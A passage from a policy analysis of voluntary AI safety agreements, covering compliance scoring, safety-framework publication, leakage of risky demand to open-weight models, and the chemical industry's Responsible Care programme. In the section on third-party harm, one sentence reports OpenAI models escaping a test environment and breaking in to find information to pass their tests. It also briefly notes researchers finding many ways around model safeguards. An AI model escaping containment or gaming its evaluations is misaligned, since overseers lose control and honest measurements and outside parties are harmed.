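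Before the Accord's signatories agreed to the deadlines described earlier, a company without an outside auditor could have kept saying that it was still looking for one. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the signatories also agreed to announce, by 31 December 2026, a process for introducing controls to stop models from entering systems unexpectedly.

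On 1 January 2027, anybody can ask each signatory for the name of its auditor, but some of the terms are still loose. The board committee's meeting is only an aim, and the "minimum internal standards" may mean six different standards. A company could also announce a process for introducing controls well before it introduces them.

The EU Code sets precise deadlines for the work it requires, but a company can sign or withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version, so a signatory could presumably decline a stricter update.

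In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 signatories to the whole Code. By September eight of those names had gone and one company had joined, leaving 21. The Commission did not give reasons on its list. All the large developers stayed, and the missing names were those of much less prominent organisations, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute. They may have withdrawn, changed their names or found that they did not provide a general-purpose model, so the drop is not good evidence that companies are avoiding the Code.

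### The case for letting companies sign part

Partial signing can bring in a company that would otherwise sign nothing, but it improves safety only if the company commits to something it would not have done anyway. In the five-developer example, a firm benefits enough from provision B to follow it without an agreement, so signing only B makes the firm a signatory without changing its behavior.

Suppose instead that B returns 1.5 to the firm rather than 2.5, so the firm loses 0.5 by doing it. Suppose also that someone enforces whatever firms sign. An ordinary firm still loses 2.5 on provision A, but a more safety-minded firm loses only 0.8 because it values the result for its own sake. The table compares the two firms' choices, leaving out what they gain from other firms' work.

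| Choice | Ordinary firm | Safety-minded firm |
|---|---|---|
| Sign nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Sign both, for a reputation gain of 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.2 |
| Sign B only, for a reputation gain of 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign B only, for a reputation gain of 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If firms must sign both provisions or neither, the ordinary firm signs neither. If they can sign B alone and get full credit, the ordinary firm signs B, but the safety-minded firm no longer signs A. If signing B alone earns a smaller reward of 0.6, the ordinary firm signs B and the safety-minded firm signs both. In this example, partial signing works best when it earns only partial credit.

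The EU Code is fairly close to this arrangement, since a company gets the legal benefit only for the chapters it signs. The Commission also lists xAI separately from the full signatories and names the chapter it signed. Twenty-one companies signed the whole Code and one signed part of it, so the option of signing part does not seem to have drawn many companies away from the full Code. It is less certain that the option helped, because nobody has shown that xAI would have refused the whole Code without it, though it might have, and Meta refused even with the option available.

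A company sometimes signs only part of an agreement because the rest doesn't apply to it, which is not selective adoption. The EU's newer code on labelling AI-generated content had more than 180 organisations on its first list of signatories. It has one section for companies that provide AI systems and another for organisations that use them, and each can be signed independently (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). A newspaper that uses AI images but builds no AI system can sign the second section alone and leave out nothing that concerns it.

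## Which provisions AI companies have carried out

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check of whether companies had kept the 2023 White House commitments. It scores all 16 signatories on the eight provisions, using what each company had published by 31 December 2024. The average score was 53 per cent.

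### Thirty yes-or-no indicators

The researchers split the eight provisions into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase from the original text. The provision on model weights became three indicators: whether a company stores the weights securely, whether it gives access only to staff who need it, and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who might leak the weights. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it did what the phrase describes. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. A zero means the researchers found no good evidence, but the company may still have done the work.

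Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Companies earned about half of the available points, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers agreed much more often than that, but the scores still depended a lot on judgement, so a gap of a few points between two companies means little. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

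The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring companies is far bigger. OpenAI scored 83 per cent (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 per cent and Microsoft with 73 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

Scores also differ widely between provisions. The last column of the table is calculated from the published scores and covers only the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

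| Provision | Average of all 16 companies | Average of the six Forum members |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | 100% |
| Public reports on models | 64% | 81% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% |
| Sharing of safety information | 53% | 83% |
| Red-teaming (testers try to make a model misbehave) | 35% | 67% |
| Work on problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% | 50% |
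| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% |
| Protection of model weights | 17% or 23% | 44% |

The paper gives two averages for the protection of model weights, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results section. Protection of weights ranks last with either figure. The averages differ because the text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, which gives 17 per cent, while the detailed score sheets give it full marks, which raises the average to 22.9 per cent. The text also lists only Anthropic as having an insider-threat programme, but the score sheets include Palantir too.

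### Do companies skip the expensive provisions?

In the five-developer example, a firm carries out the provision that pays for itself and skips the one that mostly benefits others. Nobody has published an estimate of what each White House provision costs a company, so we can only compare the scores with rough guesses of those costs.

Some contrasts within a single provision fit the theory well. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which is also good advertising, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. All 16 had joined a suitable forum for sharing information, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, but only seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shares information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the Institute examine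 their models. Seven companies showed that their own staff did red-teaming and eight showed that outsiders did, but only two covered every risk on the White House's list.

Protecting model weights is at the bottom of the table. It should be near the top, because it was the earlier example of a provision that benefits a company enough to justify the effort.

One explanation is that companies keep their security measures secret. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could weaken it, but they add that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, so others could probably disclose more than they do. Still, a company that protects its weights well but discloses nothing gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. Another possibility is that companies protect their weights only against less capable attackers. Keeping out ordinary criminals pays for itself,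 but keeping out a foreign intelligence service costs far more, and much of the benefit goes to the people whom a stolen model might harm.

Eight companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy can't explain the low score on this provision, because such a scheme works only if outsiders know about it. High cost is also an unconvincing explanation, at least for a company that already pays people to find ordinary software bugs. Salesforce had such a programme and cited it as proof that it was keeping this promise, but it got no point because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems, which it could have done in one sentence on its website.

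Other scores depend on whether a provision applies to a company's business. Many companies were given a pass on marking AI-made audio and images because they make no models that produce either. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9 per cent, which is still higher than the average for any other provision. By contrast, some signatories that mostly don't develop models, and so have few model weights to guard, were given a zero for protecting weights rather than a pass. Part of the large gap between the top and bottom of the table therefore comes from the scoring method.

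The six Forum members are a better test because they all develop their own models. Among them, marking still ranks first and weights still rank last, though weights score 44 per cent rather than 17. Rewarding outsiders scores 75 per cent, more than double its overall average, so that average is low mainly because of the other ten companies. The top and bottom of the ranking are fairly robust, but the order in between depends on the choice of companies.

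Vague wording makes the scores less reliable, since they can be too high or too low. Companies promised to protect children, and Meta earned that point by working with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing. The promise to empower trust and safety teams is just as vague, but only Google and Inflection earned that point. Anthropic, second overall, scored zero for work on problems such as climate change and cancer, but that zero is little evidence that it develops AI unsafely.

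Cost probably explains some of the differences within provisions, such as the one between advertising a model's abilities and publishing its safety tests. The ranking of the eight provisions is much weaker evidence of cost's influence, because secrecy and poor fit affect the highest and lowest scores.

Wang and colleagues recount that a journalist at MIT Technology Review had reached similar conclusions a year after the first companies signed. She asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and marking AI content, but less evidence of sharing information and rewarding outsiders. Her findings make it a little less likely that the pattern comes only from what companies choose to put on their websites, although her evidence also came largely from the companies.

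### Early signatories and Forum members

The average of 53 per cent measures what the companies did but does not show that the agreement changed it, because Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before they signed or any companies that had not signed. The researchers recommend that future agreements require companies to report, perhaps after six months, what they did for each provision and whether they would have done it anyway.

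The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent.

These two comparisons are almost the same, because the seven early signatories are the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37 per cent, below the average of the companies that signed later. One company is too few to prove anything, but its score gives no sign that signing early matters apart from being one of the big developers. Late joiners have also done less in some environmental programmes, but a two-month difference in signing dates doesn't explain much here, when both groups had over 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better.

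The Forum may help its members, for example through its technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice. But its members are also large companies at the frontier of AI, with more reason to test for dangerous abilities and more staff to write about it. Most members also earned a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, but leaving out that indicator narrows the gap only from 34 percentage points to 32. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, ten months after the Forum began. Scoring them before and after they joined would give better evidence of the effect of membership, but Wang and colleagues scored every company at a single date.

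### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because the promised safety framework was due by the Paris summit of February 2025. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to set thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The law firm also lists a promise to be open about how the company carries out its commitments.

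METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of the published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed the following position in late 2025:

| | Original 16 signatories | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 10: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | 2: Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | 2: IBM, Samsung | None |
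| Published nothing | 4: Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 2: 01.AI, Minimax |

At least six of the original 16 companies missed the deadline or met it only in part. IBM merely summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

A company could publish a framework and still not keep the whole promise. In the week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 companies had not fully kept it. The group named Mistral, Meta and xAI, although Meta and xAI had just published frameworks. Jimmy Pham, quoted in the group's announcement, worried about companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through. Such a company corresponds to the firm in the five-developer example that collects 1.5 for signing and skips provision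 A.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine leading developers, uses more recent evidence, gathered up to 3 June 2026. Seven of the nine signed at Seoul. Two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu.ai), still had no published framework nearly 16 months after the deadline. The two non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, had none either. This doesn't show that signing led companies to publish frameworks, because both non-signatories are Chinese, and the Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese developers may make fewer voluntary promises because they deal with their regulators in other ways.

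Few of the thresholds in the five published frameworks are numerical, so outsiders often can't tell what evidence would force a company to act. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group. Reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model. A company can therefore publish thresholds, as it promised, and still decide for itself what to do when a model crosses one.

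### The promise to stop

The Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks stay above the company's own thresholds is probably the most burdensome provision in any of the agreements, because a company that stops can fall behind its competitors. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Freshfields' summary of the Seoul promise includes no exception for competitors' actions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

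This fits the theory of free-riding better than anything in the White House scores. The four companies rank highest in the index, so they do not simply ignore their promises. They kept many of the less demanding ones and loosened the one that could set them back the most. Some gave the reason the theory predicts, that rivals might not do the same.

But the evidence is not conclusive. Companies might never have kept their old pledges under pressure, in which case the new wording may only be more honest. Some of the reviewers think the change has done real damage, and one argued that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. A separate question is whether a promise that depends on what rivals do is worse than an unconditional one that nobody expects a company to keep.

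### What the 2026 safety index adds

The Institute's index covers more than promises, with 37 indicators in six domains, from testing to whistleblower protection. A panel of seven experts studies the evidence and gives each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every expert grades every domain. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averages the grades on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+). The table shows the four domains closest to the provisions of the voluntary agreements.

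| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | B− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D− | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D | D | F |
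| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D− | F |

"Risk assessment" covers testing for dangerous abilities, by staff and by outsiders. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. On average, the nine companies did best at sharing information and worst at existential safety. As with the White House commitments, they find it easier to describe a model than to do difficult safety work on it, but some information-sharing indicators only record whether a company signed an agreement or answered the Institute's survey. Companies also get credit on one indicator for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, which none of them had promised to do, so a low grade does not necessarily mean that a company broke a promise.

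The panel's comments on outside testing are more useful here than the grades. Almost no company lets a truly independent party review its safety evaluations. Some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay the outsiders who test their models. OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders finished their tests only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. In such cases, a company can still say it has arranged outside testing, and it would get full credit on a yes-or-no indicator.

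The public knows very little about how companies have carried out two of the White House provisions, protecting model weights and sharing information. The Institute does not try to grade companies on the first, because they rarely disclose enough. On the second, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to tell each other about threats and flaws. The Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but it did not say which members or what kinds of incidents were involved, so outsiders cannot tell whether any member is free-riding.

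Since February 2025, developers have been able to fill in a questionnaire on their safety practices under the Hiroshima AI Process, a scheme of the G7 group of rich democracies, and the OECD publishes the answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken part, but Meta, xAI and Mistral, which are also based in G7 countries, have not. Filling in the questionnaire takes little work compared with outside testing, so these three companies are more likely avoiding the scrutiny that follows publication, or they see no point in taking part.

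The index also offers some evidence on why xAI signed only the most demanding chapter of the EU Code. Reviewers described "gaping holes" in the company's risk assessment and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, less than a year after it had signed the chapter, which covers both subjects. Perhaps xAI expected signing to require little of it, because the AI Office could not enforce anything until August 2026, two months after the Institute stopped collecting evidence. However, the panel may have missed some of xAI's work, because signatories send much of the required paperwork to the AI Office and need not publish it, and xAI did not answer the Institute's survey.

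Among these nine companies, signing more agreements does not go with better grades. Mistral signed at Seoul and signed the whole EU Code but came last, while Meta refused the Code and came fourth. Mistral replied that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, and some safeguards make less sense for a model that the developer no longer controls, but that doesn't explain why the company has not published the framework it promised.

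The Institute graded eight of the nine companies in its previous edition, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced in December 2025. Since then, Meta's overall grade has risen, four companies' grades have fallen and three have stayed the same. Between the two editions, the Institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one expert joined the panel, so a slightly lower grade may reflect the changes in grading as much as any change in the company.

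## How risk moves to companies outside the agreement

Even if every signatory kept every promise, an agreement might not make anybody safer. Customers a signatory turns away may go to a company outside the agreement that asks fewer questions. A signatory's own model may also harm people and firms outside the agreement. Recruiting more signatories would leave rejected customers with fewer alternatives, but it would do little for those a signatory harms directly.

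### When a cut in risk increases harm

Leakage is the share of a signatory's cut in risky activity that reappears at companies that haven't signed. The term comes from climate policy. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, define it as the change in emissions in the rest of the world divided by the change in emissions in the countries with the policy. They measure both changes against a scenario without the policy.

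Suppose signatories sell a risky service, such as an AI agent that searches software for security flaws, and agree to cut their sales by 10 units. Outsiders respond by selling 4 more units, so leakage is 40 per cent. Each unit sold by a signatory causes harm of 1, but each unit sold by an outsider causes harm of 3, because outsiders don't check who is buying. Harm from signatories falls by 10 and harm from outsiders rises by 12, so total harm rises by 2 even though customers buy 6 fewer units.

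In general, an agreement increases total harm if leakage multiplied by relative harm exceeds 1. Relative harm is the harm per unit from an outsider divided by the harm per unit from a signatory. In the example, 0.4 times 3 is 1.2, so the agreement increases total harm.

| Outsiders' response to a cut of 10 | Leakage | Relative harm | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell 4 more | 40% | 3 | +2 |
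| Sell 4 more | 40% | 1 | −6 |
| Sell 2 more | 20% | 3 | −4 |
| Sell 2 fewer | −20% | 3 | −16 |

In the last row, outsiders copy the signatories instead of taking their customers. High relative harm then makes the agreement more effective, because each unit dropped by an outsider removes three times as much harm as one dropped by a signatory.

Leakage includes only the outside sales that the agreement caused. Suppose signatories cut their sales by 10 units and outsiders sell 4 more. If the outsiders would have sold those 4 units anyway, leakage is zero, and the signatories' cut has prevented the harm from all 10 units.

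Much lower leakage can still break up a group of signatories. In the five-developer example, four firms carry out provision A, and each gets a benefit of 4 at a cost of 3.5. If the fifth firm takes on enough risky business to cancel more than an eighth of that benefit, each member's benefit falls below its cost, and the four would do better to stop.

### Estimates from climate policy

Economists have studied leakage in climate policy, where a carbon price in one country can push production into another. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of schemes that cap emissions and let firms trade permits. In 25 of them, leakage estimates from economic models ranged from −8 to 90 per cent and averaged 27 per cent. A negative figure means that emissions outside the scheme also fell, for instance because cleaner technology spread. At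 27 per cent, total harm would rise only if a unit outside the scheme did more than 3.7 times as much harm as a unit inside it.

Studies of what happened after such schemes began give a different picture. Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of international trade and found no significant effect, perhaps because the EU gave vulnerable industries generous free permits. But four studies of investment together showed a clear shift to places without a carbon price, and some found a stronger effect in industries that can move easily.

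In the models, leakage falls sharply as participation grows. When a scheme covers an extra 10 per cent of global emissions, estimated leakage is about 5 percentage points lower. In one model, EU leakage caused by its industries becoming less competitive drops from 28 per cent to 3 per cent if China joins its efforts.

These figures apply only partly to AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so relative harm is 1 and total emissions rise only if leakage exceeds 100 per cent. An AI company outside the agreement may have much weaker safeguards, so leakage below 100 per cent could still increase total harm. Customers can also switch chatbots in minutes, while moving a steelworks takes years. But an outsider's model may be much less capable than the one a signatory withheld, whereas foreign steel may be just as good as domestic steel.

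Carbon prices are also compulsory. A voluntary agreement that companies adopt only symbolically causes no leakage, because they turn nobody away.

### Customers, staff and money

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, which hosts AI models for others to download, switched models because of safeguards while investigating a break-in that July. Its staff first sent the attack records to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had more than 17,000 logs to analyse, according to TechNode (2026). It then did the work on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

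This is direct evidence that a user will move when a developer refuses a request, and can do so quickly. But Hugging Face was defending itself, so its switch did not add to harm. One company's experience also cannot establish a leakage rate. To estimate one, researchers would need usage figures from before and after a developer tightened its safeguards, for both that developer and its rivals.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as concluding that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. His argument assumes that leakage is close to 100 per cent and that outside models are good substitutes. It is a fair objection to safeguards that block tasks any free model can do, but it is weaker for tasks that only the best models can do, because users have no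 substitute for those.

Researchers who tire of waiting for safety tests may also take valuable knowledge to a less careful rival, though others may leave a careless company for a signatory. Investors who dislike delays could put their money into companies outside the agreement. The data centres that AI developers depend on are hard to move, but investors can choose to build new ones elsewhere. Blomquist and colleagues call it "regulatory flight" when developers shift their activities to places with lighter rules, but they give no figures on how often this happens.

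A company can also move risk outside the agreement without anybody leaving. Chen and colleagues report that regulated firms in China's regional carbon markets transferred emissions to sister firms outside the scheme. In Tokyo and the neighbouring prefecture of Saitama, by contrast, companies also cut emissions at sites that the rules did not cover. An AI developer might similarly apply safeguards to its flagship model and release another model that its promises do not cover. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a White House framework for voluntary reviews of cyber risk covers certain closed models and reportedly omits open ones.

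### How far open models trail closed ones

Developers cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users and repair safeguards. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these options for good, as the UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Anyone who downloads the model can strip out its safeguards and run it in private.

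A dangerous service that signatories withhold may still become available once an open model is good enough to provide it. Two organisations have estimated how long that takes. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks, then looked for older closed models that had done equally well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* combines many test results into indexes of ability and compares when open and closed models reached the same score.

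| Measurement | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, GLM-5.3 (October 2026) | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, average since January 2026 (published in May) | 4 months |

It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed by that measure. But Epoch AI's general average was about 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026. AISI also cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

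When the field moves quickly, models only a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. According to Epoch AI, the general gap of 4 months equals 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model when it came out, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

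These measurements show when a substitute becomes available, but not how many people use it because a signatory turned them away. Open models would probably improve even without a safety agreement, and most of that improvement isn't leakage. The agreement causes leakage only when it leads someone to use an outside model instead of a signatory's.

The delay suggests that leakage grows with time. In the first weeks after signatories restrict a new ability, an attacker may find no other model that offers it. Half a year later, an open model may have the same ability, possibly for less money. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Restraint by signatories would still give software companies and hospitals several months to repair their defences.

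Relative harm is harder to estimate, but one comparison suggests that it could be high. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. However, another nonprofit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of models from xAI and Google, which both signed the Accord. A determined attacker may therefore get help from a signatory's model too, at least until the company fixes the flaw.

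Some companies outside the agreement are at least as careful as those in it. Microsoft stayed out of the Accord but had signed the earlier agreements, so a customer who moved there would not obviously do more harm.

### What Chinese developers have promised

Three Chinese developers have signed the Seoul commitments: Z.ai in 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). None of them had published a safety framework by late 2025, and The Next Web found that Z.ai had not published one for GLM-5.2 either.

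When Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, the company behind that model had signed at Seoul but not in Washington, so the move counts as leakage from the Washington agreement but not from the Seoul one. A signatory that doesn't keep its promises can accept customers whom other companies have turned away as easily as an outsider can, and adding signatories would not prevent this.

Chinese companies also have commitments of their own. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The alliance belongs to CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The text asks companies to:

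- set up teams to manage safety and risk;
- test their models rigorously;
- protect data and secure their infrastructure;
- be more open about their models;
- carry out safety research.

This list follows the summary of *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The summary includes no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high, but it is only a few lines long and may have left one out.

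China requires developers to register generative AI services offered to the public, in a process that resembles licensing. As of 2024, the tests in this process covered content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, thinks China's rules in general aim more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. A Chinese developer can therefore operate under strict regulation and still offer a service that an American signatory has withdrawn because of such risks.

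### When outsiders follow signatories

The Chinese commitments are also the best evidence that outsiders copy signatories. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the commitments used language similar to the Seoul text, including promises to test for severe threats and to be open about what models can and cannot do. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed at Seoul, but they made much the same promises seven months later.

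However, companies can copy wording more easily than conduct. A year and a half later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave both companies an F for risk assessment. The companies may do more than they publish, but the similar wording alone does not show that their models became safer.

There are some signs that Chinese companies are changing how they release models. In September 2026, AI Safety in China noted that GLM-5.3 had a staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step. This gives the developer time to find problems before publishing the weights, but not the control it would keep over a closed model.

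Outsiders may also improve for their own reasons, as in the chemical industry, where non-members improved faster than members of the industry's safety programme. In a race, a company's rivals may also slow down when it does. They partly did so in Gan's model, so leakage there was negative.

Buyers could also push outsiders to adopt safeguards. If a bank gets used to seeing independent test reports from signatories, it may demand them from every supplier, and an outsider that wants the contract will have to pay for testing. But some buyers want fewer safeguards. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that a company under attack can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code. Buyers' influence will depend on whether they bear the risk themselves. A bank would suffer if its chatbot leaked customer data, while a customer who wants help with an attack would pay extra for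 a model that doesn't screen requests.

### Harm to people who signed nothing

A signatory can also harm a third party directly, as happened in the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke in to look for information that would help them pass OpenAI's tests.

Developers have too little reason to prevent such harm even when they cooperate perfectly with each other. The five-developer example counts only what the firms gain. Suppose instead that a safety measure costs each firm 6, and that each firm that adopts it creates a benefit of 1 for each of the five firms and 10 for the public. If all five adopted it, each would pay 6 and receive 5, so they would unanimously leave the measure out of their agreement. Yet each firm's effort would have brought total benefits of 15 for a cost of 6. This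 happens without free-riding or leakage, because the public, which would benefit most, has no part in the decision.

Many people deal with a model only through a deployer, a company that builds a product on somebody else's model. Suppose a small software firm uses a developer's model to answer patients' questions for a clinic. The developer's promises do not bind the firm, which did not sign the agreement. The developer can pass on some duties by contract, for example by requiring the firm to have a nurse check urgent cases, and it can cut off access if the firm refuses. The firm relies on the developer's account of what the model can do and how it failed in tests. If the developer tested carelessly and missed a flaw, the firm's product will have the same flaw, and the firm and the clinic's patients may have no way to detect it.

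With an open-weight model, the deployer has to do much more of the safety work. Only the deployer can monitor its users, block dangerous requests or withdraw a faulty version from its computers. It can buy or download tools to help, such as a small model from Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. But the deployer has to know that it needs such a filter, install it and keep it up to date, and a small firm may be much worse at this than the developer that published the weights.

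## Free-riding in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The oldest AI agreement dates from 2023, so researchers cannot yet track its signatories over a decade. Economists have done this for Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the US chemical industry's main trade association set up in 1989. The association made adopting the whole programme a condition of membership, so the programme's record also gives some evidence on whether an all-or-nothing rule stops firms from leaving the costly parts to others.

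### A reputation that every firm shared

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public was already losing trust in chemical companies. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Investors didn't either, at least after Bhopal. Lenox, in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), recounts that shares in other chemical firms fell along with Union Carbide's.

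An industry in this position has a reputational commons, meaning that all its firms share a reputation that any one of them can damage. A firm that spends heavily on safer plants also improves the reputation of rivals that spend nothing, and a rival's accident can undo the gain. In the five-developer example, only signatories get the reputation gain of 1.5, but a shared reputation is more like the benefit of provision A, which every firm receives no matter who pays for it.

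Some firms have so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that they would gain from joining even if others did nothing. King and Lenox give Du Pont as an example. They also see a weakness in this kind of commons, which is that a trade association can try to protect its industry's reputation by changing what people think about the pollution instead of reducing it. Fishermen who overfish run out of fish, so they have to deal with the overfishing itself.

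### Compulsory codes with voluntary targets

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, had about 180 members, which together made most of the industry's output. Each member had to adopt all ten of Responsible Care's principles and all six of its codes. The codes contained more than 100 management practices and covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, emergency planning, transport and the safe use of products.

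But the codes listed practices for firms to adopt without setting targets for the results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no figure. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each firm set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but had never done so by the time of the study. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The weak enforcement was partly due to competition law, which limits the penalties that rivals may agree to impose on each other.

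Under the all-or-nothing rule, a member firm therefore had to adopt every code, but it decided for itself how much work each one required. This is like requiring all five developers to accept provision A but letting each decide that an hour of outside testing is enough.

The association relied on advice and embarrassment rather than penalties. It held thousands of meetings a year, where leading firms could help slower ones and chief executives could find out how their firms compared. King and Lenox asked whether this was enough to stop free-riding.

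### Dirtier firms were likelier to be members

They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the amount of each that a firm may spill before it has to take emergency action. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much.

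They then predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its narrow sector, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction. This let them compare a paint factory with other paint factories of similar size rather than with a fertiliser works.

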